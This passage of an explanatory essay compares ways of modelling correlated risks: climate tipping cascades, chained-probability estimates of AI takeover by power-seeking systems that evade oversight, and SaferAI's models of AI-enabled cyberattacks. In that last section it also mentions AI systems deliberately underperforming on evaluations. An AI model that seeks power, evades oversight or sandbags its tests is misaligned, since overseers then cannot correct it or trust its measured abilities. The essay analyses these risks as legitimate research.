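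At d = 0.3, about a third of the tipping required interaction, but all of it required warming, because without warming every element would have stayed at −1 and had no effect on the others. Warming's share is therefore 100% and interaction's is 33%. These add up to 133% for the same reason that the shares for smoking and asbestos added up to 170%.

These shares apply only at 2°C. With no warming, no element tips, so the couplings have no effect. Above 6°C, every element has passed its own threshold, so the couplings add little. Any estimate of how much interaction contributes to a risk therefore needs to state the level of the driver.

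### Links that reduce the risk

A weaker AMOC carries less heat north, which cools Greenland. In one climate model, a complete collapse cooled parts of Europe by up to 8°C. Suppose Greenland has a threshold of 2°C, the AMOC has already collapsed, d is 0.2 and the link strength is −5. The AMOC then contributes −0.20, and Greenland does not tip until warming reaches about 3°C.

The full set of runs shows the same effect. With d = 1, interaction lowered the average tipping temperature by 2.75°C for the AMOC, 1.2°C for West Antarctica and 0.5°C for the Amazon, but tended to raise it for Greenland. An AMOC collapse helps preserve Greenland's ice, although the collapse is itself dangerous. A model that treated the two as independent, or included only the links that spread damage, would miss this protection.

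Greenland's meltwater weakens the AMOC, and a weaker AMOC protects Greenland. This loop might limit the damage. A 2017 study that treated each element as either on or off suggested that the loop could stabilise the climate, but Wunderling and colleagues found that it might not be enough to stabilise the system as a whole. *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate* (2019) describes conditions in which both elements might tip before reaching their own thresholds, though only as a mathematical possibility.

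*Climate tipping point interactions and cascades* (Wunderling, von der Heydt and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence for a larger set of links. Carbon Brief's *Exploring the risks of cascading tipping points in a warming world* counts 13 of the review's 19 interactions as destabilising. Utrecht University's *Destabilising interactions in the climate system* counts nine as destabilising, two as stabilising and three as unclear. About two-thirds are destabilising by either count, which is too few for a modeller to assume that any given link is.

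The review also includes parts of the climate that may not be tipping elements themselves. Arctic summer sea ice, for example, shrinks almost in proportion to carbon dioxide, but it can amplify abrupt changes elsewhere. Like the brief power cuts in the outage example, such components can raise the chance that at least one element tips, but the four-element model leaves them out.

It also leaves out effects that occur only when several elements act together, because each link joins only two. *Effect of higher-order interactions on tipping cascades on complex networks* (2025) adds group interactions to abstract networks. Cascades then start at lower coupling strengths than with pairwise links alone, although group interactions that push elements back towards their original state can restrain cascades.

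### Feedback on the warming itself

The 2021 model takes global temperature as given, so a tipped element cannot change it. In reality, a dying forest or thawing permafrost releases carbon, which causes more warming. This is a feedback loop, in which an effect changes its own cause.

Suppose, for illustration, that emissions from human activity warm the world by 2°C, and that every degree of warming releases enough carbon to add another 0.1°C. The first round adds 0.2°C, that adds another 0.02°C, and so on:

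2 + 0.2 + 0.02 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.1) = 2.22°C

If each degree of warming added another 0.5°C, the total would be 4°C. If each degree added 1°C or more, the sum would have no limit, and the model would need another process to stop the warming.

Fault trees and Bayesian networks cannot represent such a loop directly, because their arrows cannot lead back to their starting point. A modeller can get around this by splitting time into periods, so warming in one decade kills trees in the next, and the carbon they release adds to warming in the decade after that. Wunderling's equations handle the loop between Greenland and the AMOC in much the same way, but with very small time steps.

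Loops also make double counting easy. If a temperature forecast already includes carbon from thawing permafrost, adding a permafrost loop counts that carbon again. Leaving a loop out is sometimes reasonable. For example, Wunderling and colleagues note that losing all the ice on Greenland and West Antarctica would add less than 0.2°C to global temperature.

The carbon feedbacks also seem fairly weak. SciTechDaily's *Earth's Future at Risk* reports a 2025 study by Jakob Deutloff, Hermann Held and Tim Lenton, which found that carbon from Amazon dieback and permafrost thaw would probably not cause enough warming to tip other elements. The article also gives "a 62% average risk of crossing one or more tipping points" under current policies. This could mean that the study's 16 elements each have a 62% risk on average, in which case about ten would be expected to tip, or that there is a 62% chance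 of at least one tipping, which is a much milder forecast.

William Ripple and colleagues were more worried in February 2026. Lundeberg (2026), in *Course correction needed quickly to avoid pathway to 'hothouse Earth' scenario*, describes their paper as a synthesis of research on feedback loops and 16 tipping elements, several of which appear closer to destabilising than scientists had believed. In The Independent's *Scientists warn of rising risk of Earth becoming irreversible ‘hothouse’*, Ripple says that a weakening AMOC could make Amazon dieback more likely, and the carbon released would amplify warming. The two papers agree that the carbon loop adds warming. Whether it adds enough to tip anything else depends on its size, which Deutloff and colleagues estimated directly.

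### Objections to the model

In *Interactive comment on “Interacting tipping elements increase risk of climate domino effects”* (2020), an anonymous referee objected that the equations were too conceptual to support any conclusions about the real climate. Wunderling, Donges and colleagues replied that they meant the model to generate hypotheses for more detailed models to test, and that it could not make predictions. Their reply is a fair defence of the finding that ice sheets tend to start cascades and the AMOC tends to pass them on, but it gives much less support to a figure like 61%, which depends directly on the threshold ranges.

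Another referee complained that the link strengths were more or less guessed, and suggested estimating them from physical climate models. Wunderling and colleagues answered that most of those models lacked interactive ice sheets, and that calibrating only some of the links would bias the comparison. They also said that the 2009 survey had included leading experts, and that they had sampled the full range of its answers. When the referee called the survey very rough and more than ten years old, they added physical evidence for the direction of each link, but acknowledged that this evidence could not determine the links' strengths.

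In the survey, experts estimated that Greenland's tipping would make an AMOC collapse up to ten times as likely, and the model uses that ratio to set the strength of Greenland's effect on the AMOC. The ratio must therefore describe Greenland's effect at a given temperature. If it also reflected that worlds in which Greenland has tipped tend to be warmer, the model would count warming twice, once in the ratio and once in its separate term for warming.

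The referee also criticized the time scales, arguing that ice sheets start the cascades simply because they have the lowest thresholds, and that their meltwater takes a long time to affect anything else. The researchers accepted the point and described the cascades as long-term commitments. Their simulations cover at least 98,000 years, so an element that "tips at 2°C" may take millennia to tip.

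The 2023 paper partly addresses this by letting temperature peak and then fall. When the peak rose from 2°C to 4°C, the AMOC's chance of tipping rose from 25% to 51%, but Greenland's rose only from 14% to 16%, because an ice sheet responds too slowly for a temporary peak to have much effect. A common driver can therefore affect some pathways mainly through its peak and others through its duration.

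Wunderling and colleagues point out another problem with their own model. It represents dependence between the elements but draws all the thresholds and link strengths independently, which they think is probably unrealistic. For instance, if scientists have underestimated how sensitive ice is to warming, they may have set the thresholds for both ice sheets too high. Suppose the two thresholds always fell at the same point in their ranges, so that a low threshold for Greenland meant a low one for West Antarctica. With the links switched off, the chance that at least one ice sheet tips by 2°C would drop from 63% to 50%, and the chance that both do would double from 13% to 26%.

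## AI takeover estimates built as a chain of conditions

Unlike the climate model, estimates of the probability that AI systems will take control of the world from humans have no equations to connect their elements. The people who make these estimates therefore usually list conditions that would all have to hold and judge how likely each one is.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The paper considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that can plan and understand what they could gain from power over people. Power is useful for almost any goal, so systems with the wrong goals might try to take it. Carlsmith split this scenario into six premises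 about the years up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
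| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit every premise. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without explaining in the report which probabilities had changed. Even if the first premise were certain, the product would rise only to 7.9%, so he had probably raised his probabilities for later premises too.

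Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so the product equals the probability that all the premises are true, even if they depend on each other, as long as Carlsmith assumed the earlier premises when estimating each later one.

The premises share drivers. Competition gives companies a reason to build these systems and makes them more willing to deploy ones they don't fully trust. It also hurts cautious developers, who pay for safety measures their rivals skip, just when the world needs them to help contain the dangerous systems. Rapid growth in capability makes the first premise more likely and leaves less time to learn from small failures before large ones.

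An appendix to the report makes it possible to work out the size of one of these links. There Carlsmith repeats the estimate with only three premises, leaving out the one about incentives, and lowers the 40% for premise 3 to 35%. His reason is that if nobody much wants these systems, fewer unsafe ones will look attractive enough to deploy. Since he thinks incentives will be strong 80% of the time, the 35% implies a figure of only 15% for worlds where they are weak:

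0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%

Putting the 35% into the six-premise chain would give 4.5% instead of 5.1%. This error is small, but similar errors at every step would compound.

### The multiple stage fallacy

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people make such slips so reliably that they should give up the method. The entry *Multiple stage fallacy* in the online encyclopedia Arbital explains his argument using a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, and so at most a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 75%.

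A simple model shows how both numbers could seem reasonable. Suppose that in 2015 Trump had a 20% chance of being a strong candidate, who would pass any given stage 90% of the time, and an 80% chance of being a weak one, who would pass 40% of the time. His chance of passing any single stage, judged in advance, is 50%, but each success makes it more likely that he is strong.

| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
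|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing, given that he passed the earlier ones | 50% | 58% | 68% | 77% | 83% | 87% |

The product is 11%, seven times the chance of winning six independent coin tosses. After four successes, the chance of passing the last two is 72%. The close match with the prediction markets is luck, but any mixture of strong and weak candidates would produce the rising pattern.

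Silver knew about conditional probability, but according to Arbital that is not enough, because people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by dividing it into more stages, and a sceptic will be tempted to do so. They also forget that the outcome may come about in other ways. Silver's sixth stage, for example, was a fight at the party convention, which never took place because Trump had already won enough delegates.

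*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise argues that multiplying conditional probabilities for the stages of an AI takeover produces estimates that are systematically too low.

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his numbers were conditional. For example, he had thought it unlikely that running a simulation of his brain would cost too much, because a world that could scan frozen brains would probably have very cheap computers. He agreed that the difficulty of imagining such a world properly is a reason to trust the results less, but he thought that working through the steps is still better than guessing the answer directly. Businesses do this all the time, he wrote, when they estimate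 how many people will get through each step towards becoming a customer.

In the business example, a company can calculate the conditional probabilities directly by counting how many of last month's visitors went from one step to the next. Those in an AI takeover estimate can't be calculated this way because there are no past cases that reached premise 4, so the business example is less reassuring than it looks.

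### Where Carlsmith and Soares disagree

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied Yudkowsky's criticism to the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'* (2021). He argued that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares suspected that it mostly reflected the number of steps.

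Carlsmith's numbers offer little support for this. His three-premise version multiplies 65%, 35% and 20% to get 4.6%, so halving the number of premises did not raise his answer. This is a weak test, though, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. The two versions are also slightly inconsistent. Any future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three, so the shorter chain should give at least the 5.1% that the longer one gives.

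Soares's numbers moved in the direction he had predicted. He got 77% with three premises and 69% with six, and he thought even 77% was probably too low.

Carlsmith had also reversed the argument, listing ways humanity might avoid catastrophe and arriving at a 95% chance that it would. Soares objected that this doesn't test for the bias, because any one of those ways is enough, so middling probabilities raise the estimated chance of survival. A fair test would list several things that humanity must all get right. Someone who gave three such requirements 50%, 75% and 60% would conclude that humanity has only a 22.5% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

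Carlsmith replied that this calculation depends on the claim that survival requires all three. We might, for instance, survive with an incompetent research community if the technical problem is easy. Some predictions really are long conjunctions, such as that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Carlsmith thought that if a hidden factor connects the steps, the modeller should make it a premise. In Trump's case, the premise might be "Trump is a very effective campaigner". This is the same remedy as fixing the state of a common driver, and the modeller must also count the cases where Trump wins without being a very effective campaigner.

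For AI, Carlsmith's candidates for such a factor included very rapid progress and a generally incompetent response by civilisation. He saw little real-world connection between how hard the technical problem is and when powerful AI arrives. But a person's estimates of the two might still be correlated, because learning that the pessimists were right about one would make them more credible about the other.

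The argument over method can explain only part of the gap between 5% and 77%. The answers to the three-premise version show where the rest comes from.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| Deployed systems cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| All three | 5% | 77% | 17 |

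The largest disagreement is over the last step. Soares doubted there would be many warnings, because a system able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be close to being able to kill everyone. He also expected society to waste any warnings it got, as he thought it was doing with COVID-19. Carlsmith expected a much stronger reaction, and pointed to how far people turned against nuclear power after accidents that did far less harm. Soares had a somewhat different class of AI systems in mind, so the two were not answering exactly the same question. Even so, their separate estimates for each step show that they disagree much less about the timing of AI than about what happens after deployment, which would have been easy to miss if they had debated only the totals.

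### Routes outside the chain

Perfect conditional probabilities would still give the probability of only one route to the outcome:

P(takeover) = P(every premise is true) + P(takeover happens although some premise is false)

Carlsmith describes his estimates as lower bounds because some scenarios fall outside his chain of conditions. Researchers might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or accidentally deploy one that nobody found attractive. A system that lacks one of his three defining properties might also seek power.

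A small probability of takeover by such routes can matter because it applies to a large share of possible futures. Carlsmith's numbers imply a 44% chance that these systems become possible but premise 2 or premise 3 fails. If 5% of those futures ended in takeover anyway, the total would rise from 5.1% to 7.3%. Carlsmith told Soares that he did not expect the missing routes to account for more than half of the risk. He thought that almost any AI takeover scenario would involve the last three premises, so the missing routes would generally bypass only the earlier ones.

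Carlsmith did not intend his 5% as an estimate of the total risk from AI. He studied only systems that seek power against human wishes, so the estimate also leaves out people who use AI to seize power for themselves.

### Drawing each step separately

A single number for each premise doesn't show how uncertain people are about it. Carlsmith's low-end estimates for all the premises gave an overall probability of about 1%, and his high-end estimates gave about 40%. When he sampled each premise from a range, the results varied less because high and low values partly cancelled out. He warned that this sampling missed some of the correlations between premises.

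In 2022 the health economist Alex Bates, writing online as Froolow, published a much more elaborate calculation of this kind in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. He adapted Carlsmith's structure by taking the invention of powerful AI as given and adding a step to exclude AI that people deliberately order to destroy humanity. He collected estimates for each step from 42 people on internet forums and ran 5,000 simulations. Each simulation picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each step, and multiplied the answers together.

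About half of the runs came out below 3%, and about one in twenty at 50% or higher. Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, which he described as almost ten times lower than most experts believed.

The results are low because multiplying by another probability can lower the product but never raise it. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give 1.3%, and even an answer of 100% at a sixth step would leave the product at 1.3%.

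Drawing the answer to each step separately makes low results more common. Suppose half of the respondents answer 90% at all six steps and the other half answer 20%. The first group's estimate of the overall risk is 53%, and the second group's is 0.006%. With separate draws, a run usually mixes the two groups, and two answers of 20% are enough to bring the product below 3%. The product falls below 3% in 89% of runs, although half of the respondents put the risk at 53%. The average across runs is 2.8%, compared with 26.6% if each run takes all six answers from one person.

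This is a different problem from using marginal probabilities in the chain. Each respondent's answers are conditional, so each respondent's own product can be perfectly valid. The separate draws break the connection between a person's answer at one step and the same person's answer at the next, much as Wunderling's model drew the thresholds of the two ice sheets separately. For two answers X and Y, the average product is

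E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

and separate draws set the covariance to zero. If people who worry about one step tend to worry about the others, the calculated average is too low. If they tend to worry less, it is too high.

Bates acknowledged that the method is very fragile when the steps are correlated. For example, he wrote that powerful AI might come from simulating human brains, which might also make it easier to give it human values. He experimented with allowing for correlation and concluded that the objection was not fatal, but that fixing the problem would take a better statistician. He also merged steps that seemed to overlap, leaving four, and found somewhat fewer runs with very low risk.

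Some readers objected to how he summarised the runs. The 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds, which very low values pull down sharply, and one reader put the ordinary average at 9.65%. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a world with a 1% risk of catastrophe or one with a 49% risk. The probability of catastrophe is then 25%, and someone betting on it should use that number, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. That method is a respectable way to combine several forecasters' opinions about one event, but that doesn't make it the right way to average over worlds we might be in.

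Bates replied that no average can replace the full distribution. His main point was that we more likely than not live in a low-risk world, and that funders should spend more on finding out whether we do. But the shape of the distribution also depends on drawing each answer separately. In the example with two groups, keeping each person's answers together cuts the share of runs with a risk below 3% from 89% to 50%. Other critics added that every run assumed the same chain. If takeover can also happen by routes that the chain omits, fewer worlds have a risk close to zero.

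The survey was more useful for showing where respondents disagreed. The 14 who considered themselves experts gave answers close to the others' on most steps. The exception was whether humans could contain an AI system that had started to misbehave. Non-experts put the chance of failure at about one in two, while experts put it at about three in four.

### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive. In a technical plateau, scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. If neither happens, humanity may survive through alignment, in which the AI systems' goals give them no reason to destroy it. The last possibility is oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such a reason.

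The three philosophers treat these as layers in a Swiss cheese model of accident prevention, in which every layer has holes and an accident happens only if it passes through a hole in each. They illustrate the model with several imaginary people, who assign each layer a chance of working given that the previous ones have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
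|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

For someone who gives each of the four layers a 5% to 25% chance of working, the paper reports a risk of roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, since 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32. All these numbers cover a few thousand years and count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as "destroyed", so they are not comparable with Carlsmith's estimate of the risk by 2070.

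Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. If someone thinks there is an 80% chance that at least one of the two plateaus occurs, their estimate falls below 5% only if they also think there is more than a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works when neither plateau occurs.

They present the focus on survival as a way to make optimists defend their assumptions, but it does not change the arithmetic. Destruction still requires every item on the list to happen, though the items are now failures of safety. The opposite of each of Carlsmith's six premises is also a survival story, and those six stories would give the same 5%. If each of four safety layers has a 50% chance of failing, the result is 1 in 16, which is the moderate optimist's 6.25%. If Yudkowsky is right about how people handle long chains of conditions, people will underestimate the risk in this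 model too.

Cappelen and colleagues recognise that survival depends on whether the holes in the layers are independent, and their conditional probabilities allow for dependence. They say the challenges facing each story are structurally independent, but later accept that those facing alignment and oversight partly overlap. An AI system in conflict with humans, for instance, is also harder to oversee. Competition could plausibly weaken all four layers. It brings in money and talent that help overcome scientific obstacles, makes a ban harder to agree on, leaves less time for alignment work, and tempts developers to give up some control for more capability.

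Suppose someone has no idea how reliable the layers are, except that they all have the same failure rate, which could equally well be anything from 0 to 100%. The first layer then has a 50% chance of failing. But its failure suggests that the rate is high, so the second has a 67% chance, the third 75% and the fourth 80%:

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 = 1/5

The chance of destruction is 20%, more than three times the moderate optimist's figure, even though each layer still has a 50% chance of failing. Without any assumption about how the failures are related, the chance that four such layers all fail could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

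*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025), a commentary on the survival-stories paper, similarly argues that structural relationships between the layers make the probability of doom higher than an indifferent person might first suggest. It also distinguishes risk from uncertainty. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends that policymakers use tools besides subjective probabilities to handle uncertainty, because so little evidence supports those probabilities. For the survival stories, a range like 0% to 50% at least shows how much depends on the unknown relationship between the layers.

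The layers can also interfere with each other. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful system evades the technology and destroys humanity.

Suppose, for illustration, that a ban has a 30% chance of happening and that oversight has a 20% chance of working if there is no ban. If nothing else can prevent a takeover, the risk is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. Better technology then doubles oversight's chance to 40%, but by preventing accidents it cuts the chance of a ban to 10%. The risk falls only to 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. An analyst who updated only the oversight figure would report 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%.

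Cappelen and colleagues suggest that safety advocates should plan to use accidents, or near-accidents, to win support for a ban. They do not claim that preventing a given accident is always a mistake, since the accident might have had little effect on the chance of a ban, and the people it would have harmed also matter.

### When one layer is not enough

The survival model assumes that humanity is safe if any one layer holds. In a published reply, *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that this is true only of some risks. She uses Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, in which an agent with centralised control causes a sudden catastrophe, and accumulative risks, in which many systems gradually weaken until a shock brings them down together. She gives nuclear war as an example of a decisive risk and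 a financial crisis as an example of an accumulative one. Banks become more fragile and more entangled over the years until one event exposes them all, so no single bank causes the crisis.

AI could create an accumulative risk if governments, companies and armies all came to depend on it without suitable safeguards. That would not require extremely powerful systems, so a technical plateau might not prevent it. Vredenburgh therefore proposes revising the model's causal pathways. She would also count a future in which people survive with very low wellbeing as an existential catastrophe.

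The simplest way to include this is to add a term for catastrophes that happen even though a layer has held. If the moderate optimist gives these a 5% chance, the total risk is

6.25% + 93.75% × 5% = 10.9%

Cappelen and colleagues could answer that they define a technical plateau strictly, as one that leaves AI too weak to threaten humanity's survival. If this definition covers accumulative risks, the original formula still holds. But AI would then have to stop improving much sooner, so the probability of a plateau should be lower, which adds the extra risk back into the estimate.

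Accumulative risk also weakens the hope that accidents will lead to a ban. Vredenburgh points out that before the financial crisis, banks that ran short of cash could borrow from other banks, so their individual problems didn't cause alarm or lead to stricter rules. A society that depends on AI might likewise absorb one shock after another until it reaches a tipping point. She suggests testing how well social systems would withstand AI failures, as central banks now stress-test commercial banks.

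Her last concern is whether regulators assess AI systems one at a time or together. Under the precautionary principle, regulators should avoid actions with a high enough chance of very serious harm. But each new system may add only a tiny amount of risk and bring obvious benefits, so a regulator who considers them one at a time could approve every one, yet find the combined risk unacceptable when looking at all the approvals together. The principle does not determine which approach is right.

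## AI-enabled cyberattack models with one capability behind every factor

Cyberattacks happen every day, so researchers can model AI-enabled ones starting from records of ordinary attacks, whereas estimates of AI takeover have no comparable records to start from. The safety nonprofit SaferAI built nine models of AI-enabled attacks and published the results in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) describes the models, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) explains the method.

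Each model covers one kind of attacker, target and attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state agencies. Two pairs of models differ only in the size of the victim, to test whether AI lets attackers take on larger targets. Every model calculates an expected yearly loss:

loss = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

Uplift usually means the increase in a risk factor that comes from access to an AI system. Suppose that 100 criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, that 5% of the attacks succeed, and that each success costs $1 million. The expected loss is $100 million a year. AI then raises the number of groups to 150, the attempts per group to 30, the chance of success to 10% and the cost of each success to $1.2 million. The expected loss rises to $540 million, although no factor more than doubles.

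The chance of success is itself calculated from a chain of steps. Murray and colleagues take these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network. An attack succeeds only if every tactic in its scenario does. They leave out a tactic, or set its chance to 100%, if other parts of the model already cover its failures. For example, the chances for several other tactics may already allow for failures to avoid detection. If security software stops half of all attackers and a model allows for this in two places, the model will show a quarter of them getting through instead of half. Double counting an obstacle in a chain therefore makes the risk look lower, unlike double counting an entry in a list, which makes it look higher.

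### How one score reaches every factor

The models first estimate each factor without AI, mostly from records of incidents from before attackers widely used it. They then estimate the effect of AI using two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Experts look at a benchmark task and estimate what a factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve that task and all the easier ones.

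A Bayesian network holds these estimates together. Each variable's probability depends on the variables with arrows pointing to it, called its parents. The probability of any complete set of values is a product:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The three outages from the hacking-tool example form a small network, with one arrow from the tool to each outage. The network needs seven numbers: the chance that the tool spreads, and two chances for each outage, one if the tool spreads and one if it doesn't. A full table of every combination would need 15. A network needs fewer numbers only when it has few arrows, because a yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no parents needs 1,024 numbers of its own.

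In SaferAI's networks, the benchmark score takes the place of the hacking tool. Once the score is fixed, the factors that depend on it can be multiplied, and a higher score can raise all of them together. If the user doesn't know how capable the attackers' AI will be, the network can draw a score at random and then draw the factors for that score. This avoids multiplying the number of attackers expected with strong AI by the success rate expected with weak AI.

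The score captures only part of the correlation. Some factors depend on Cybench and others on BountyBench, and an AI system that does well on one will usually do well on the other. A user who treats both scores as uncertain and samples them independently loses this correlation. Attackers with the same AI also differ in skill, which affects every tactic. Each scenario fixes the attacker's general skill level, which removes some of this variation. Murray and colleagues write that a modeller can add a shared cause such as skill as another parent node, or use a copula when the cause is unclear. They left copulas out of the cyber models for simplicity.

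The network also conditions each tactic on the one before it:

P(attack succeeds) = P(s₁ | score) × P(s₂ | s₁, score) × P(s₃ | s₂, score) × …

where s₁ is success in the first tactic, and so on. The full chain rule would condition s₃ on both s₁ and s₂. The shorter version is exact if nobody can complete a tactic without having completed all the earlier ones. Otherwise it loses information. For the three outages, conditioning each one only on the last gives 0.074 × 0.166 × 0.166, or 0.20%, when the correct figure is 0.24%. This is still much closer than the 0.04% that comes from assuming independence.

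### Human and simulated experts

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine made estimates for one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies, where criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. The model has ten factors, and each expert estimated every factor at five levels of AI capability, making 50 sets of estimates. Each set contained a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay within that range. The experts made their estimates alone, discussed them, and then made them again.

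For the other eight models, the researchers simulated experts by giving the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented personas with different security backgrounds and asking each for estimates. One human expert then checked the estimates for implausible values.

To combine the estimates, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, calculates the loss, and repeats this many times. Bates's simulation of AI takeover instead picked a respondent separately for each step. The two methods can give very different results. If one expert thinks that AI triples all four factors and another thinks that it changes none of them, using the same expert for every factor gives a multiplier of 81 or 1, for an average of 41. Picking an expert separately for each factor gives each factor an average multiplier of 2, so the average product is 2⁴, or 16.

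The same gap can appear within one expert's answers. Someone who is unsure whether AI helps criminals at all might give each factor an even chance of tripling. If AI helps with either all four factors or none, the average multiplier is again 41, but drawing each factor independently gives 16. Asking for a range for each factor does not reveal that all four ranges reflect the same doubt.

The simulated experts also have a common driver, since a misjudgement by Claude Sonnet 4.5 could affect all five personas and eight of the nine cyberattack models. The personas disagreed with each other less than the human experts did, which Murray and colleagues acknowledge might reflect a lack of diversity.

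Both groups estimated the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the factors magnifies a shared tendency like this. If the estimates for the number of actors, the attempts and the damage are each 55% too low, the estimated loss is about one-eleventh of the true loss. The human experts predicted much larger increases in loss than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger. Nobody knows the true figures, so the comparison can't show which group was closer.

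### What the models found

Murray and colleagues compared three levels of capability: no useful AI, the best AI available in late 2025, and AI that could solve even the hardest tasks they had selected from both benchmarks. The AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. The third level raised it much further. They found no consistent pattern in whether AI helps weak or strong attackers more, and no clear sign that it would lead ransomware groups to shift to larger companies.

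In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, the AI of late 2025 lowered the expected loss. The simulated experts explained that current tools could mislead skilled attackers and get in their way. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical reason. For quantities such as damage, their method uses a distribution whose average is

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

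Suppose that without AI the most likely damage from an attack is $2 million, with a range of $1 million to $15 million and an average of $4 million. A simulated expert then estimates that with AI the most likely damage is $2.5 million, with a range of $1.5 million to $3.5 million. The average falls to $2.5 million, even though the expert thinks AI makes a typical attack worse. The simulated experts often gave narrow, symmetric ranges like this, so some of the apparent benefit of AI probably comes from how they express uncertainty.

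Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They have more confidence in comparisons, such as which risks to address first.

The benchmarks have also aged quickly. The middle level assumed AI that solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a perfect score on the 35 Cybench tasks the company runs, so the Cybench half of the hypothetical third level was reached within about four months. Progress on BountyBench is harder to judge, because Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* has results for only 28% of the possible combinations of its ten AI agents and 24 items. BountyBench scores also matter more, because the human experts' estimates rose faster with them than with Cybench scores.

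Once AI models reach the maximum score on a benchmark, it can no longer act as a common driver in the risk model. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, even though the released version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits (ways to take advantage of software flaws). SaferAI's networks would treat two models with perfect Cybench scores as equally capable, and the factors linked to Cybench would not change as capabilities improved further. SaferAI's rules call for benchmarks that the best models have not yet saturated, so Cybench no longer qualifies.

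Scores can also be too low because testers fail to bring out everything an AI system can do, or because the system deliberately underperforms. Murray and colleagues expect this to be such a large common cause of underestimated risk that its probability would matter more than any other number in the models. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a score is too low and, if so, that the true capability would double all four factors. The expected loss is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 16, or four times the original estimate. Adjusting each factor separately would give only 1.2⁴, or about 2.1 times. All nine models would underestimate risk at once, so their errors would not cancel out.

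### Dividing the increase among the factors

In the example with $540 million of losses, how much of the dollar increase comes from each factor depends on the order in which the factors change. Doubling the chance of success adds $100 million if it happens first and $270 million if it happens last.

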